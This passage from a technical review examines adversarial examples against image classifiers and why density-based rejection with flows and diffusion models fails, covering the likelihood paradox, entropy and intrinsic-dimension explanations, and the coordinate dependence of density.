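| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Compared with unrestricted attacks, attacks restricted to the manifold had to go 3.6 to 6.2 times as far, and attacks restricted to the perpendicular directions only 1 to 3% farther. But the last two columns are nearly the same measurement. Over short distances a classifier is roughly linear, and the shortest attack follows its gradient. If the gradient is R times as long as its part along the manifold, an attack confined to the manifold must go R times as far as an unrestricted one.

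The ratios for random directions further weaken the case for the dimpled model. Under that model, the classifier is unusually sensitive in perpendicular directions, so adversarial perturbations should be more perpendicular than random ones. This holds only for CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial perturbations have a larger component along the manifold than random ones do. The large number of perpendicular directions is enough to explain most of the paper's measurements.

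### How far confident answers extend

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the same problem from the classifier's side. For each class, they consider all the inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from an image of pure static, follow the gradient that raises the class probability, and stop once it passes 0.9. They summarise the spread of the samples by the participation ratio,

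$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance is in one direction and equals the number of dimensions if every direction has the same variance.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the region's ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, it exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, it was more than 135,000, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or random typing.

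Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment. They argue that it causes adversarial examples, because a region that fills nearly all of the input space comes close to every image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, each dimension that the region lacks adds one sixth to the expected squared distance from a random point. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions that had lower ratios and were farther from random starting points, but even the most robust had ratios of around 250. Sampling produced recognisable animals only for a few classes of the more robust networks, where the ratio was comparatively low, such as 80 for deer in one network and 307 for dogs in another.

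The participation ratio measures how the samples spread, not the dimension of the region they lie in. That region has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, because a network's output changes continuously and the region therefore includes a small neighbourhood of each of its inputs. The samples begin as static, which spreads evenly in every direction, and they keep most of that spread if the search stops after a short move. The high ratio therefore mainly reflects that almost every starting point was close to an input the network classifies confidently, which is still an important finding.

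The comparison with photographs also overstates the gap between networks and people. People recognise a cat under light static, so the set of images they would call a cat is much larger than the set of cat photographs. The correlation across 18 networks does not establish that shrinking the region would make a network robust.

The result nevertheless supports part of the case for density-based rejection. Samples that look like static have no true label and so are not adversarial examples, but a confidence threshold would accept them. A test based on the true density should reject them.

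### The argument that on-manifold examples matter more

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones and that adversarial training neglects them. If they are right, premise 1 is more doubtful than the other experiments suggest. They first approximate the manifold with a generator that takes the class as an input, and compare pixel attacks with latent-space attacks. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under each.

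| Dataset | Training | Pixel attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Against classifiers with standard training, the latent-space attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. It was far stronger against adversarially trained classifiers, but the comparison is uneven because the pixel attack was limited to small changes, such as 4/255 per value on ImageNet, while the latent-space attack could change the pixels by any amount.

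Failures of the generator may also explain some of the low accuracies. Xiao and colleagues rely on the class input to preserve the label, which does not guarantee that the image still belongs to the class. The comparison also omits the accuracy on reconstructed images without any attack. If the generator already distorts a photograph enough to fool the classifier, the error is wrongly attributed to the attack.

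Their second approximation lets them apply the same length limit to the perturbations they compare. They compute the covariance matrix of each class's training images and restrict perturbations to the directions of greatest or least variance. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier had 12% accuracy against attacks in the 500 directions of greatest variance and 22% against attacks in the 500 of least variance. For an adversarially trained classifier and 1,000 directions, they report 66.43% accuracy for the greatest variance and 58.74% for the least, which would contradict their conclusion. They probably swapped the two figures.

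Five hundred directions of high variance approximate the data manifold poorly, because they describe how a whole class of photographs varies, while real images vary around a given photograph in far fewer ways. A photograph of a horse plus a faint pattern made from these directions may not be an image that a camera could produce. The experiment shows that classifiers are sensitive to patterns common in photographs, but it does not show that the attacked images lie in the support of the data distribution.

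Xiao and colleagues also analyse a model in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. They find that adversarial training increases a variance λ by the factor

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda}},$$

where L is smaller for stronger attacks. With L = 10, a variance of 1 grows by 19%, while a variance of 0.01 grows almost 14-fold. Training against pixel attacks thus mostly thickens the distribution in the directions where the data hardly vary. This would explain why it does so little against latent-space attacks.

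In the same model, if the data lie exactly in a subspace, off-manifold attacks raise the loss without limit, while the loss from on-manifold attacks stays finite. The loss here is the negative log-likelihood of the input, so an infinite loss means that the input has zero density. The result does not directly show which attack causes more misclassifications.

Much like adversarial training, noise training on Squiggles removed most of the errors that pixel attacks could reach and left mainly those near the true class boundary. The more defensible conclusion from this work is that density-based rejection can be expected to catch a smaller share of a classifier's errors as the classifier becomes more robust to pixel attacks.

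### How much a perfect support test would catch

A rejector that knew the support exactly and refused everything outside it would work very well against ordinary pixel attacks on FONTS or Squiggles. The adversarial examples on FONTS were measurably off the manifold, and Kindermans and Staats infer from their knowledge of the generating process that nearly all of those on Squiggles were too. An attacker who knew about this rejector would have to search on the manifold, where the best attack Kindermans and Staats tried produced errors on 5.2% of images instead of 87%. Premise 1 therefore describes the attacks that researchers usually run well, though it is false as a claim about all adversarial inputs.

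How many errors remain depends on the classifier's test error. At 60 × 60 pixels, the latent-space search raised the Squiggles error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, about fourfold. At 120 × 120 pixels, it raised a more accurate network's error rate from 0.41% to 1.38%, a little more than threefold. This rough proportion fits the results on FONTS and EMNIST but does not hold in general. On the spheres, nearly every point had an error nearby, although the error rate was too low to measure. Squiggles is less vulnerable because its errors cluster around the true class boundary, far from most curves.

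Rejecting curves by density does little to reduce these remaining errors, because a curve that nearly touches itself need not be rare. A rejector that could refuse the 6% of curves closest to the true boundary would remove 53% of the test errors and cut the error rate on accepted curves from 1.25% to about 0.6%. Refusing 6% of curves by a density unrelated to the errors would leave the error rate unchanged.

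A perfect support test also requires a manifold with no thickness. Real photographs contain sensor noise, which puts ordinary images slightly off any smooth surface. Suppose every Squiggles image contained the noise that Kindermans and Staats used in training. For a given curve, the natural logarithm of the noise's density would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of about 42. A perturbation of length 0.15 would lower it by only 1.8 on average, which is far too little for the rejector to detect the attack. However, a classifier trained on such noisy images would resist most of the attack.

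Nobody knows the exact support of natural images, so every result above depends on an approximation, which can be coarse. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, the average distance between a CIFAR-10 photograph and its autoencoder reconstruction was 7.88, while an unrestricted attack needed a perturbation of only about 0.3. On ImageNet, the figures were 38.8 and 0.15. The mean squared errors in the same paper imply smaller reconstruction distances, of about 0.55 and 3.9, but even these exceed the perturbations. Such an autoencoder can indicate which directions run along the manifold, but it is far too imprecise to judge whether an image has moved 0.3 away from the manifold, because it already places the original photograph farther away than that.

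## Generative models that find unfamiliar data more likely than their own

Premise 3 is that a learned density is low at the inputs the rejector should refuse. Most tests use out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. These should be easier to reject than adversarial examples because they can look very different from the training data, as a picture of a house number does from a picture of a horse.

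### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used it to score SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They also trained it on the clothing images of FashionMNIST and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
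| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform mid-grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixel values | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| FashionMNIST | Uniform black | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | Random pixel values | 8.686 |

Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model trained on animals and vehicles gives house numbers (SVHN) a higher likelihood than animals and vehicles. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension, over 3,072 dimensions, comes to about 3,300 bits, or a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁴ in density. For the digits, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension over 784 dimensions, or about 880 bits. The whole histogram of SVHN scores lies further towards high likelihood, so a few extreme images do not explain these averages. A blank grey image has an even higher likelihood, with a log-likelihood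 about 8,800 bits above that of the average test photograph. Only random static gets the low likelihood that rejecting unfamiliar inputs by density requires.

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) report an AUROC of 0.055 for the likelihood of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on SVHN house numbers, meaning that a random house number received a lower likelihood than a random photograph only 5.5% of the time. This limits how many house numbers any likelihood threshold can reject. If a threshold rejects a share α of photographs and a share r of house numbers, a random pair contains a rejected house number and an accepted photograph with probability r(1 − α). The house number has the lower likelihood in every such pair, so r(1 − α) cannot exceed 0.055. A threshold that rejects 5% of photographs can reject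 at most 5.8% of house numbers.

The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.991, and one trained on MNIST separates clothing from digits almost perfectly. The effect also occurs in models trained on CelebA (celebrity portraits) or ImageNet, which give SVHN a higher likelihood than their own data. Whenever the effect occurs in these pairs, the unfamiliar images look simpler than the training images.

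Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, so properties specific to flows cannot fully explain it. The gap was present throughout Glow's training, so early stopping would not fix it. The team also averaged the likelihoods of five Glows trained from different starting points. Ensembles can make classifiers less overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, because the members' predictions differ on them. But the averaged likelihoods were nearly identical to a single model's, and SVHN still scored higher.

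### Newer flows and diffusion models

Later models still show the effect, although not on every pair of datasets. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested ResFlow, a 2019 flow whose architecture differs from Glow's. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) tested a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and an equivalent continuous flow gives their density. The table compares the AUROC of the likelihood in these experiments with Kirichenko and colleagues' results for Glow.

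| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Glow | ResFlow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.064 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.529 | 0.635 | 0.360 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.133 | 0.880 | 0.240 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

The three groups prepared their images differently, so small differences in their results mean little. All three models fail about equally badly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but ResFlow does much better than the others on FashionMNIST and MNIST, which matters when choosing between explanations.

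Diffusion models also assign high density to stranger images than house numbers. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) started from partly noised images and steered the model towards high-density completions instead of typical ones. The results were blank images with a lot of noise, cartoon-like drawings with a moderate amount, and blurry photographs with a little. The training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling from the same model practically never produces such images, although their likelihood is far higher than that of the images it does produce.

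*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect outside images, in a speech-synthesis model used to look for mispronounced sounds.

The newest flows for images are built from transformers. *STARFlow* (2025) describes one, TARFlow, as a kind of next-token prediction, in which the model rescales each value using a prediction from earlier ones. If predictable pixels cause the effect, as Kirichenko and colleagues argue, such flows should show it too, though this is inferred from their design, not measured.

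### Less variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation starts from the shape of the log-density near the centre of the data. Write p for the model's density, p* for the training distribution and q for the unfamiliar one. If both distributions have the same mean x₀, a second-order expansion around it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,\big(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*}\big)\right\},$$

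where the Σ's are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. The matrix of second derivatives describes how the log-density curves. If it curves downwards in every direction, like a dome, then data spread widely around the centre lie further down the sides than data that stay close to it. Tightly clustered data therefore get a higher average likelihood, whatever they depict.

To evaluate this, they used a version of Glow that stretches space by the same amount at every input. Treating pixel values as uncorrelated, they need only each colour's variance, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the sums are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The predicted difference in average log-likelihood is then

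$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\left[12.3\,a_1^2 + 6.5\,a_2^2 + 14.5\,a_3^2\right],$$

where s² is the variance of the flow's simple distribution and the a's depend on the learned weights. The a's are squared, so no setting of the weights can make the difference negative. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance but leaves the subject recognisable, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. This supports the explanation that lower variance leads to higher likelihood. Variance also predicts the order of the datasets' likelihoods under a model trained on ImageNet, which has the largest variance and the lowest likelihood of the four datasets compared.

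The claim that the result holds for any weights applies only to the constant-stretch version of Glow, under an approximation that ignores correlations between pixels. It also gives the sign of the difference but not its size. A model that treats every pixel value as an independent Gaussian with the CIFAR-10 variances would favour SVHN by only about 0.13 bits per dimension, roughly an eighth of the measured gap.

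A constant-stretch flow with a Gaussian as its simple distribution cannot produce the full gap. Once training has set the overall scale, the average training image lies half a natural-log unit per dimension below the highest density the model can give, so no input can score more than 0.72 bits per dimension above the training average. The ordinary Glow scores SVHN 1.075 bits per dimension above the training data and the grey image 2.875 above. Most of that advantage must come from the stretching term, which varies with the input. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same when they split the ordinary Glow's likelihood into its two terms. SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 under the simple distribution alone, but the stretching term raised its total above CIFAR-10's.

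*Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, notes that low-variance directions dominate a flow's likelihood, so flows can rank unfamiliar data higher when those data lie closer to the peak in these directions. In photographs, differences between neighbouring pixels are low-variance directions because neighbours usually have similar colours.

### Pixels that are easy to predict

Kirichenko and colleagues explain why the stretching term favours simple images. Glow and the similar RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits the pixel values into two groups, a and b, copies a unchanged, and transforms b with the help of a neural network that receives only a:

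$$x_b \;\to\; \big(x_b + t(x_a)\big)\,e^{s(x_a)}, \qquad \text{log of the stretching} = \sum_i s_i(x_a).$$

The model gets a higher likelihood by making s large, because the stretching term is the sum of the s values. But a large s also magnifies x_b + t(x_a), and the simple distribution gives large values a low density. A large s therefore raises the overall likelihood only if x_b + t(x_a) is already close to zero, which means that −t(x_a) must predict the missing pixels well. Each time the prediction error halves, the layer can double its stretching and gain one bit for that pixel value. In these terms, an advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension corresponds to prediction errors about 2.1 times smaller.

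In many layers, groups a and b alternate in a chessboard pattern, so every missing pixel has known neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues examined a small RealNVP trained only on images of clothing and found that it easily predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black in either dataset. The values of s were especially large in plain backgrounds and patches of a single colour, which are common in simple images.

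Besides neighbouring pixels, a flow's layers can use information encoded by earlier layers to make good predictions. In another experiment, each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second and third predicted their missing halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing cannot infer the top of a digit from its bottom, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the second layer then used. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling-layer co-adaptation. It lets the flow predict almost any structured image well, including images unlike the training data.

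The training objective does not prevent a model from assigning higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density has exactly the same values at the training images and arbitrarily high values at any chosen finite set of other images. They construct it by keeping the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moving the remaining probability into tiny balls around the others. Both densities get the same training score, so the architecture and the training procedure must determine which one the model learns.

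Flows have enough capacity to tell datasets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two clearly. But a flow trained to lower the likelihood of CelebA instead of SVHN still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

They then tried to weaken the suspected mechanism by forcing the prediction network's information through a narrow layer of 10 to 150 numbers. With a narrow enough layer, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a clearly lower likelihood than clothing. The change also helped a flow trained on CelebA, but it still gave SVHN a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA. They also trained RealNVP on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of pixels. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to 0.73, and for models trained on the features of CelebA or SVHN it was above 0.999. Since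 1,792 is not much smaller than the 3,072 pixel values in an image, high dimension alone does not explain the failure on pixels.

These experiments give good evidence of the cause in coupling-layer flows, but the explanation is more tentative for other models. A similar mechanism is plausible in PixelCNN, which also predicts each pixel from others. Kamkari and colleagues consider the evidence for diffusion models inconclusive.

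### Simple images and short codes

A likelihood corresponds to a code length, so a model that gives an image a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can in principle compress it to about 1,000 bits. Simple images have short codes under almost any sensible scheme. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that image complexity accounts for most of the variation in likelihood.

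"Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models" measured an image's complexity by its compressed file size in three lossless formats and compared it with the likelihood from Glow and PixelCNN++ across 12 datasets. The correlations were between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and between −0.75 and −0.78 for those trained on FashionMNIST. File size from a PNG compressor, which has never been trained on CIFAR-10, would give an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN, close to the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

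These correlations are so strong partly because the datasets range from blank images to pure static. Among more ordinary images, likelihood does not always follow file size. Photographs of traffic signs compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.356 for file size, yet Glow assigns them somewhat lower likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.609. For CelebA the two figures are 0.414 and 0.621. Glow has therefore learned something about CIFAR-10 that a general compressor lacks, but on SVHN the difference in complexity outweighs it.

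Serrà and colleagues also changed complexity directly. They averaged static over square blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, so that it went from fine noise to a single flat colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. They attribute the rise to complexity, reasoning that nothing else differed, but averaging also reduces the variance. Blocks of 2 × 2 pixels halve the standard deviation, and blocks of 32 × 32 leave an almost uniform mid-grey, so the experiment would give the same result if variance were the cause.

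Another of their datasets separates the two explanations better. Each image is a single flat colour chosen at random, so across the dataset each pixel value is uniform between 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.083, compared with about 0.06 for CIFAR-10. Based on pixel variance alone, these images should be less likely than photographs, but Glow and PixelCNN++ assign them much higher likelihoods, with AUROCs of 0.024 and 0.006. Likelihood depends on how well the pixels of an image predict one another, and the variance of single pixels is only part of that.

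### The entropy term

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, state the argument for whole distributions. If images come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q).$$

The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the images are in themselves. It is the shortest average code length that any model could achieve. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(Q‖P_θ) is the extra length that comes from using P_θ instead of the true distribution. A rejector needs the divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, but the likelihood adds the entropy to it. Unfamiliar data from Q score higher on average than training data from P whenever

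$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) \;<\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(P).$$

Nalisnick and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. A Glow model trained on SVHN encodes SVHN test images at 2.057 bits per dimension, so the entropy of SVHN is at most that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 encodes the same images at 2.389. The divergence of SVHN from the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. This mismatch greatly lowers the likelihood of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model, but they are so much more predictable than CIFAR-10 photographs that their log-likelihood is still 3,300 bits per image higher.

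This also explains why a model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to SVHN images. The photographs have higher entropy than the SVHN images and a positive divergence from the model, and both terms lower their likelihood.

A model that gives unfamiliar images a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones could still rank many individual pairs correctly, with the familiar image as the more likely of the two. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to limit how many. If the difference in log-likelihood over random pairs has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model ranks at least 1 − σ²/μ² of the pairs incorrectly. When μ is three times σ, this bound is about 89%.

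That paper contains no experiments, but Kim and Yoon later ran one. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and scored the noisy images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC stayed low with very little noise but was close to 1 above a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.6 brightness levels out of 256.

The entropy formula predicts the noise level at which this reversal happens. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.56 levels has an entropy of log₂(2.56 × √(2πe)), or 3.40 bits per value, and adding it to an image cannot produce something more predictable than the noise alone. No model can therefore average fewer than 3.40 bits per dimension on the noisy house numbers, and Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10. Doubling the standard deviation to 5.12 levels, or 0.02 of the pixel range, raises the minimum to 4.40 bits,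 well above Glow's figure for CIFAR-10. The ranking reverses because the noise makes the pixels harder to predict, even though the house numbers are still perfectly legible.

Diffusion models show a similar dependence. For photographs of faces, Karczewski and colleagues report a 97% correlation between a model's likelihood estimates and how much information an image contains, measured by PNG file size. Blurring an image raises its likelihood.

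### High density with hardly any probability

Glow gives house numbers a higher density than photographs, yet it never generates a house number. Kamkari and colleagues' explanation is that a region can have a very high density and still hold almost no probability if its volume is small enough. They link volume to local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a given point.

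Their illustration is a model of three-dimensional data with two well-separated Gaussian components. The ordinary component holds a share 1 − δ of the probability and looks like a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The foreign component holds only δ and looks like a thin thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. Their peak densities are

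$$p_{\text{sheet}} = \frac{1-\delta}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma^2\varepsilon}, \qquad p_{\text{thread}} = \frac{\delta}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the sheet's peak density is about 634 and the thread's is about 6,349. The thread's peak is ten times higher, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from it, because its volume is 10,000 times smaller than the sheet's.

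The density on the thread is about ten times that on the sheet at typical points as well as at the peaks, because the average log-density of each component lies the same distance below its peak. A threshold that rejects 5% of the points on the sheet would reject only about 0.6% of those on the thread.

In higher dimensions the imbalance can be far greater. With these values of σ and ε, each additional direction in which the foreign data do not vary multiplies their density by 10,000 if their share of the probability stays the same. A foreign component that did not vary in ten of the ordinary component's directions could have about ten times the ordinary component's peak density while holding only 10⁻³⁹ of the probability, so little that nobody would ever see the model generate a point from it.

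This also explains why the effect occurs only one way. Unfamiliar data that vary in more directions than the training data fill a larger volume. High density throughout that volume would add up to a large share of the probability, so the model would regularly generate such images.

To test the idea on real models, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local intrinsic dimension from the flow itself. They computed the matrix of derivatives of the flow's map from latent points to images, and counted the singular values above a small threshold. Each of these corresponds to a direction in which moving the latent point noticeably changes the image. Under a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods and lower dimensions than clothing. Under a flow trained on MNIST, clothing had lower likelihoods than digits, as it should.

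Kamkari and colleagues also found that the images a model generates usually have lower likelihoods than both its training data and the unfamiliar data, which the other explanations do not address. For example, a flow trained on clothing assigns higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to its own pictures of clothing. This fits the distinction between density and probability, since a model draws its samples from regions of high probability, which need not have high density. The distinction does not explain why generated images are less likely than the training images they resemble, a question that Kamkari and colleagues leave open for diffusion models.

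### How far the explanations agree

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they describe different parts of the same sum. Small variance, short compressed files and low intrinsic dimension all tend to mean low entropy. In the example of the thread and the sheet, the sheet's entropy exceeds the thread's by log₂(σ/ε), or 13.3 bits, and the thread's divergence from the whole model is log₂(1/δ), or 10.0 bits. The difference of 3.3 bits is the factor of ten in density. Kamkari and colleagues say that the entropy argument partly agrees with theirs.

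Low entropy is not enough to make foreign data likely, because the model's distribution could still diverge enormously from theirs. Kirichenko and colleagues explain why the divergence stays limited. A flow that has learned to predict pixels from their surroundings can do so on almost any structured image. Kamkari and colleagues accept this explanation as a complement to their own, which shows how a spike in density can exist but not why images of house numbers would fall within it.

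Comparisons between models confirm that both parts matter. The entropy of a dataset does not depend on which model scores it, so when two models rank the same pair of datasets differently, the difference must come from the divergences. In Kamkari and colleagues' experiments with models trained on FashionMNIST, a flow had an AUROC of 0.085 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, while a diffusion model had 0.952. ResFlow's success with MNIST digits and the narrow layer that corrected RealNVP's ranking are further evidence. If complexity alone determined the rankings, the models would have failed in all these cases.

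The main disagreement is over whether the high likelihoods come from the true density or from the model's errors in estimating it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula assumes that both datasets have the same support, but Kamkari and colleagues think it extremely plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If they are right, the exact density of CIFAR-10 would be zero at every SVHN image, and the high likelihoods would be estimation errors. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor model fit may contribute.

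### From foreign images to altered ones

Premise 3, as a general claim about unfamiliar inputs, is false for every model family in these tests. But the tests used inputs from other datasets, and the rejector is meant to catch adversarial examples. The explanations suggest that the learned density of adversarial examples will vary greatly from one attack to another.

An ordinary pixel attack tends to add a fine, irregular pattern, which makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours. Flows are sensitive to this change. Noise of 0.01 was enough to reverse the ranking of SVHN and CIFAR-10, and the standard attack budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value, is about three times as large. Such attacks therefore probably lower an image's likelihood, as premise 3 requires.

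The drop may not take the image below the threshold, because the threshold has to be low enough to accept ordinary photographs, some of which are much harder to predict than others. A photograph of clear sky with a faint irregular pattern may still be more predictable than an unaltered photograph of gravel. Similarly, Cao and colleagues point out that the likelihood of speech is summed over the whole recording, so one wrong sound rarely makes the total very low.

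Making an image smoother, greyer or simpler should raise its likelihood. If such a change causes a misclassification, a rule that rejects only low-density inputs is more likely to accept the altered image than the original.

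## Whether an exact density would be enough

Using the exact density of the data distribution at every input would eliminate errors from learning it, but the density rule would still depend on premise 2, that low density is a suitable measure of strangeness. Le Lan and Dinh dispute this premise because an input's density depends partly on the coordinates used to describe it, and these can change while the input and its frequency stay the same.

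### The same data in different coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when volumes change. Let an invertible function f replace the numbers x that describe an input with new numbers f(x). The change loses no information, because anyone can recover x from f(x). The density at that input becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1},$$

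where the quantity between the bars is the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f stretches volume around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it. A change of units rescales every density equally and leaves the ranking alone, but an uneven change can reorder the inputs.

Converting the pixel values in an ordinary image file to amounts of light changes densities unevenly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the amount of light is roughly the stored value v to the power 2.2, so the conversion stretches the scale by a factor of 2.2v^1.2, which is smaller for dark values. If one image has every value at 0.25 and another has every value at 0.5, the conversion raises the darker image's log density relative to the brighter one's by 1.2 bits per dimension. This is larger than the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between the log densities Glow assigned to images of house numbers and the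 lower ones it assigned to CIFAR-10 test photographs.

In one dimension, a suitable function can remove all differences in density. The cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the probability of a value below x, and its slope at x is the density p(x). With F(x) as the new coordinate, the formula divides each density by itself:

$$p_{F(X)}(F(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)} = 1.$$

A standard Gaussian has a density of 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3. Replacing each value with its cumulative probability maps 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 0.9987, and both then have a density of 1. The interval from 2.9 to 3.1 shrinks to a width of 0.0009, so the few values in it are as tightly packed as those near the mean. Values beyond 3 are as rare as before, but a density threshold can no longer separate them from the rest.

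Another function reverses the ranking. If the new coordinate is the area under p² to the left of x, its slope is p(x)², so the new density is 1/p(x), which is 2.5 at the mean and 226 at x = 3. With α = 5%, the rule would reject the values within 0.063 of the mean and accept both tails. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) includes a warning to particle physicists about the same effect. Its example is a point that is the peak of the distribution in one coordinate and has zero density in another.

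Le Lan and Dinh extend both constructions to any number of dimensions, for data with positive density throughout a convex region. To make the density uniform, they apply the cumulative distribution function to the first coordinate, then to each later coordinate given the earlier ones. This is the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement. To give every point x a density s(x) of their choosing, they replace only the last coordinate:

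$$f_D(x) = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The slope of the new coordinate is p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. Here s can be any continuous function that stays above some positive number. In an image with 3,072 values, only one value changes. For example, s could be 0.1 in any ball that holds 5% of ordinary inputs and 1 elsewhere, with a smooth transition between them, and the rule would then reject the inputs in that ball.

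Fixing the distribution in advance does not remove this freedom. Flow-based models map images to a standard Gaussian, but unfamiliar images need not land far from its centre. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible function can swap a point in a dense region with one in the tail and leave the distribution as a whole unchanged. They make the distribution uniform, rotate a small ball by half a turn, with the rotation decreasing to zero at a slightly larger radius, and then undo the first step. The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform distribution stays uniform.

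Two flows can therefore assign the same density to every image and still place different images near the centre. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) similarly suggests that tests on a model's hidden variables can fail because they need the right hidden variables, which may be much harder to learn than how to generate plausible images.

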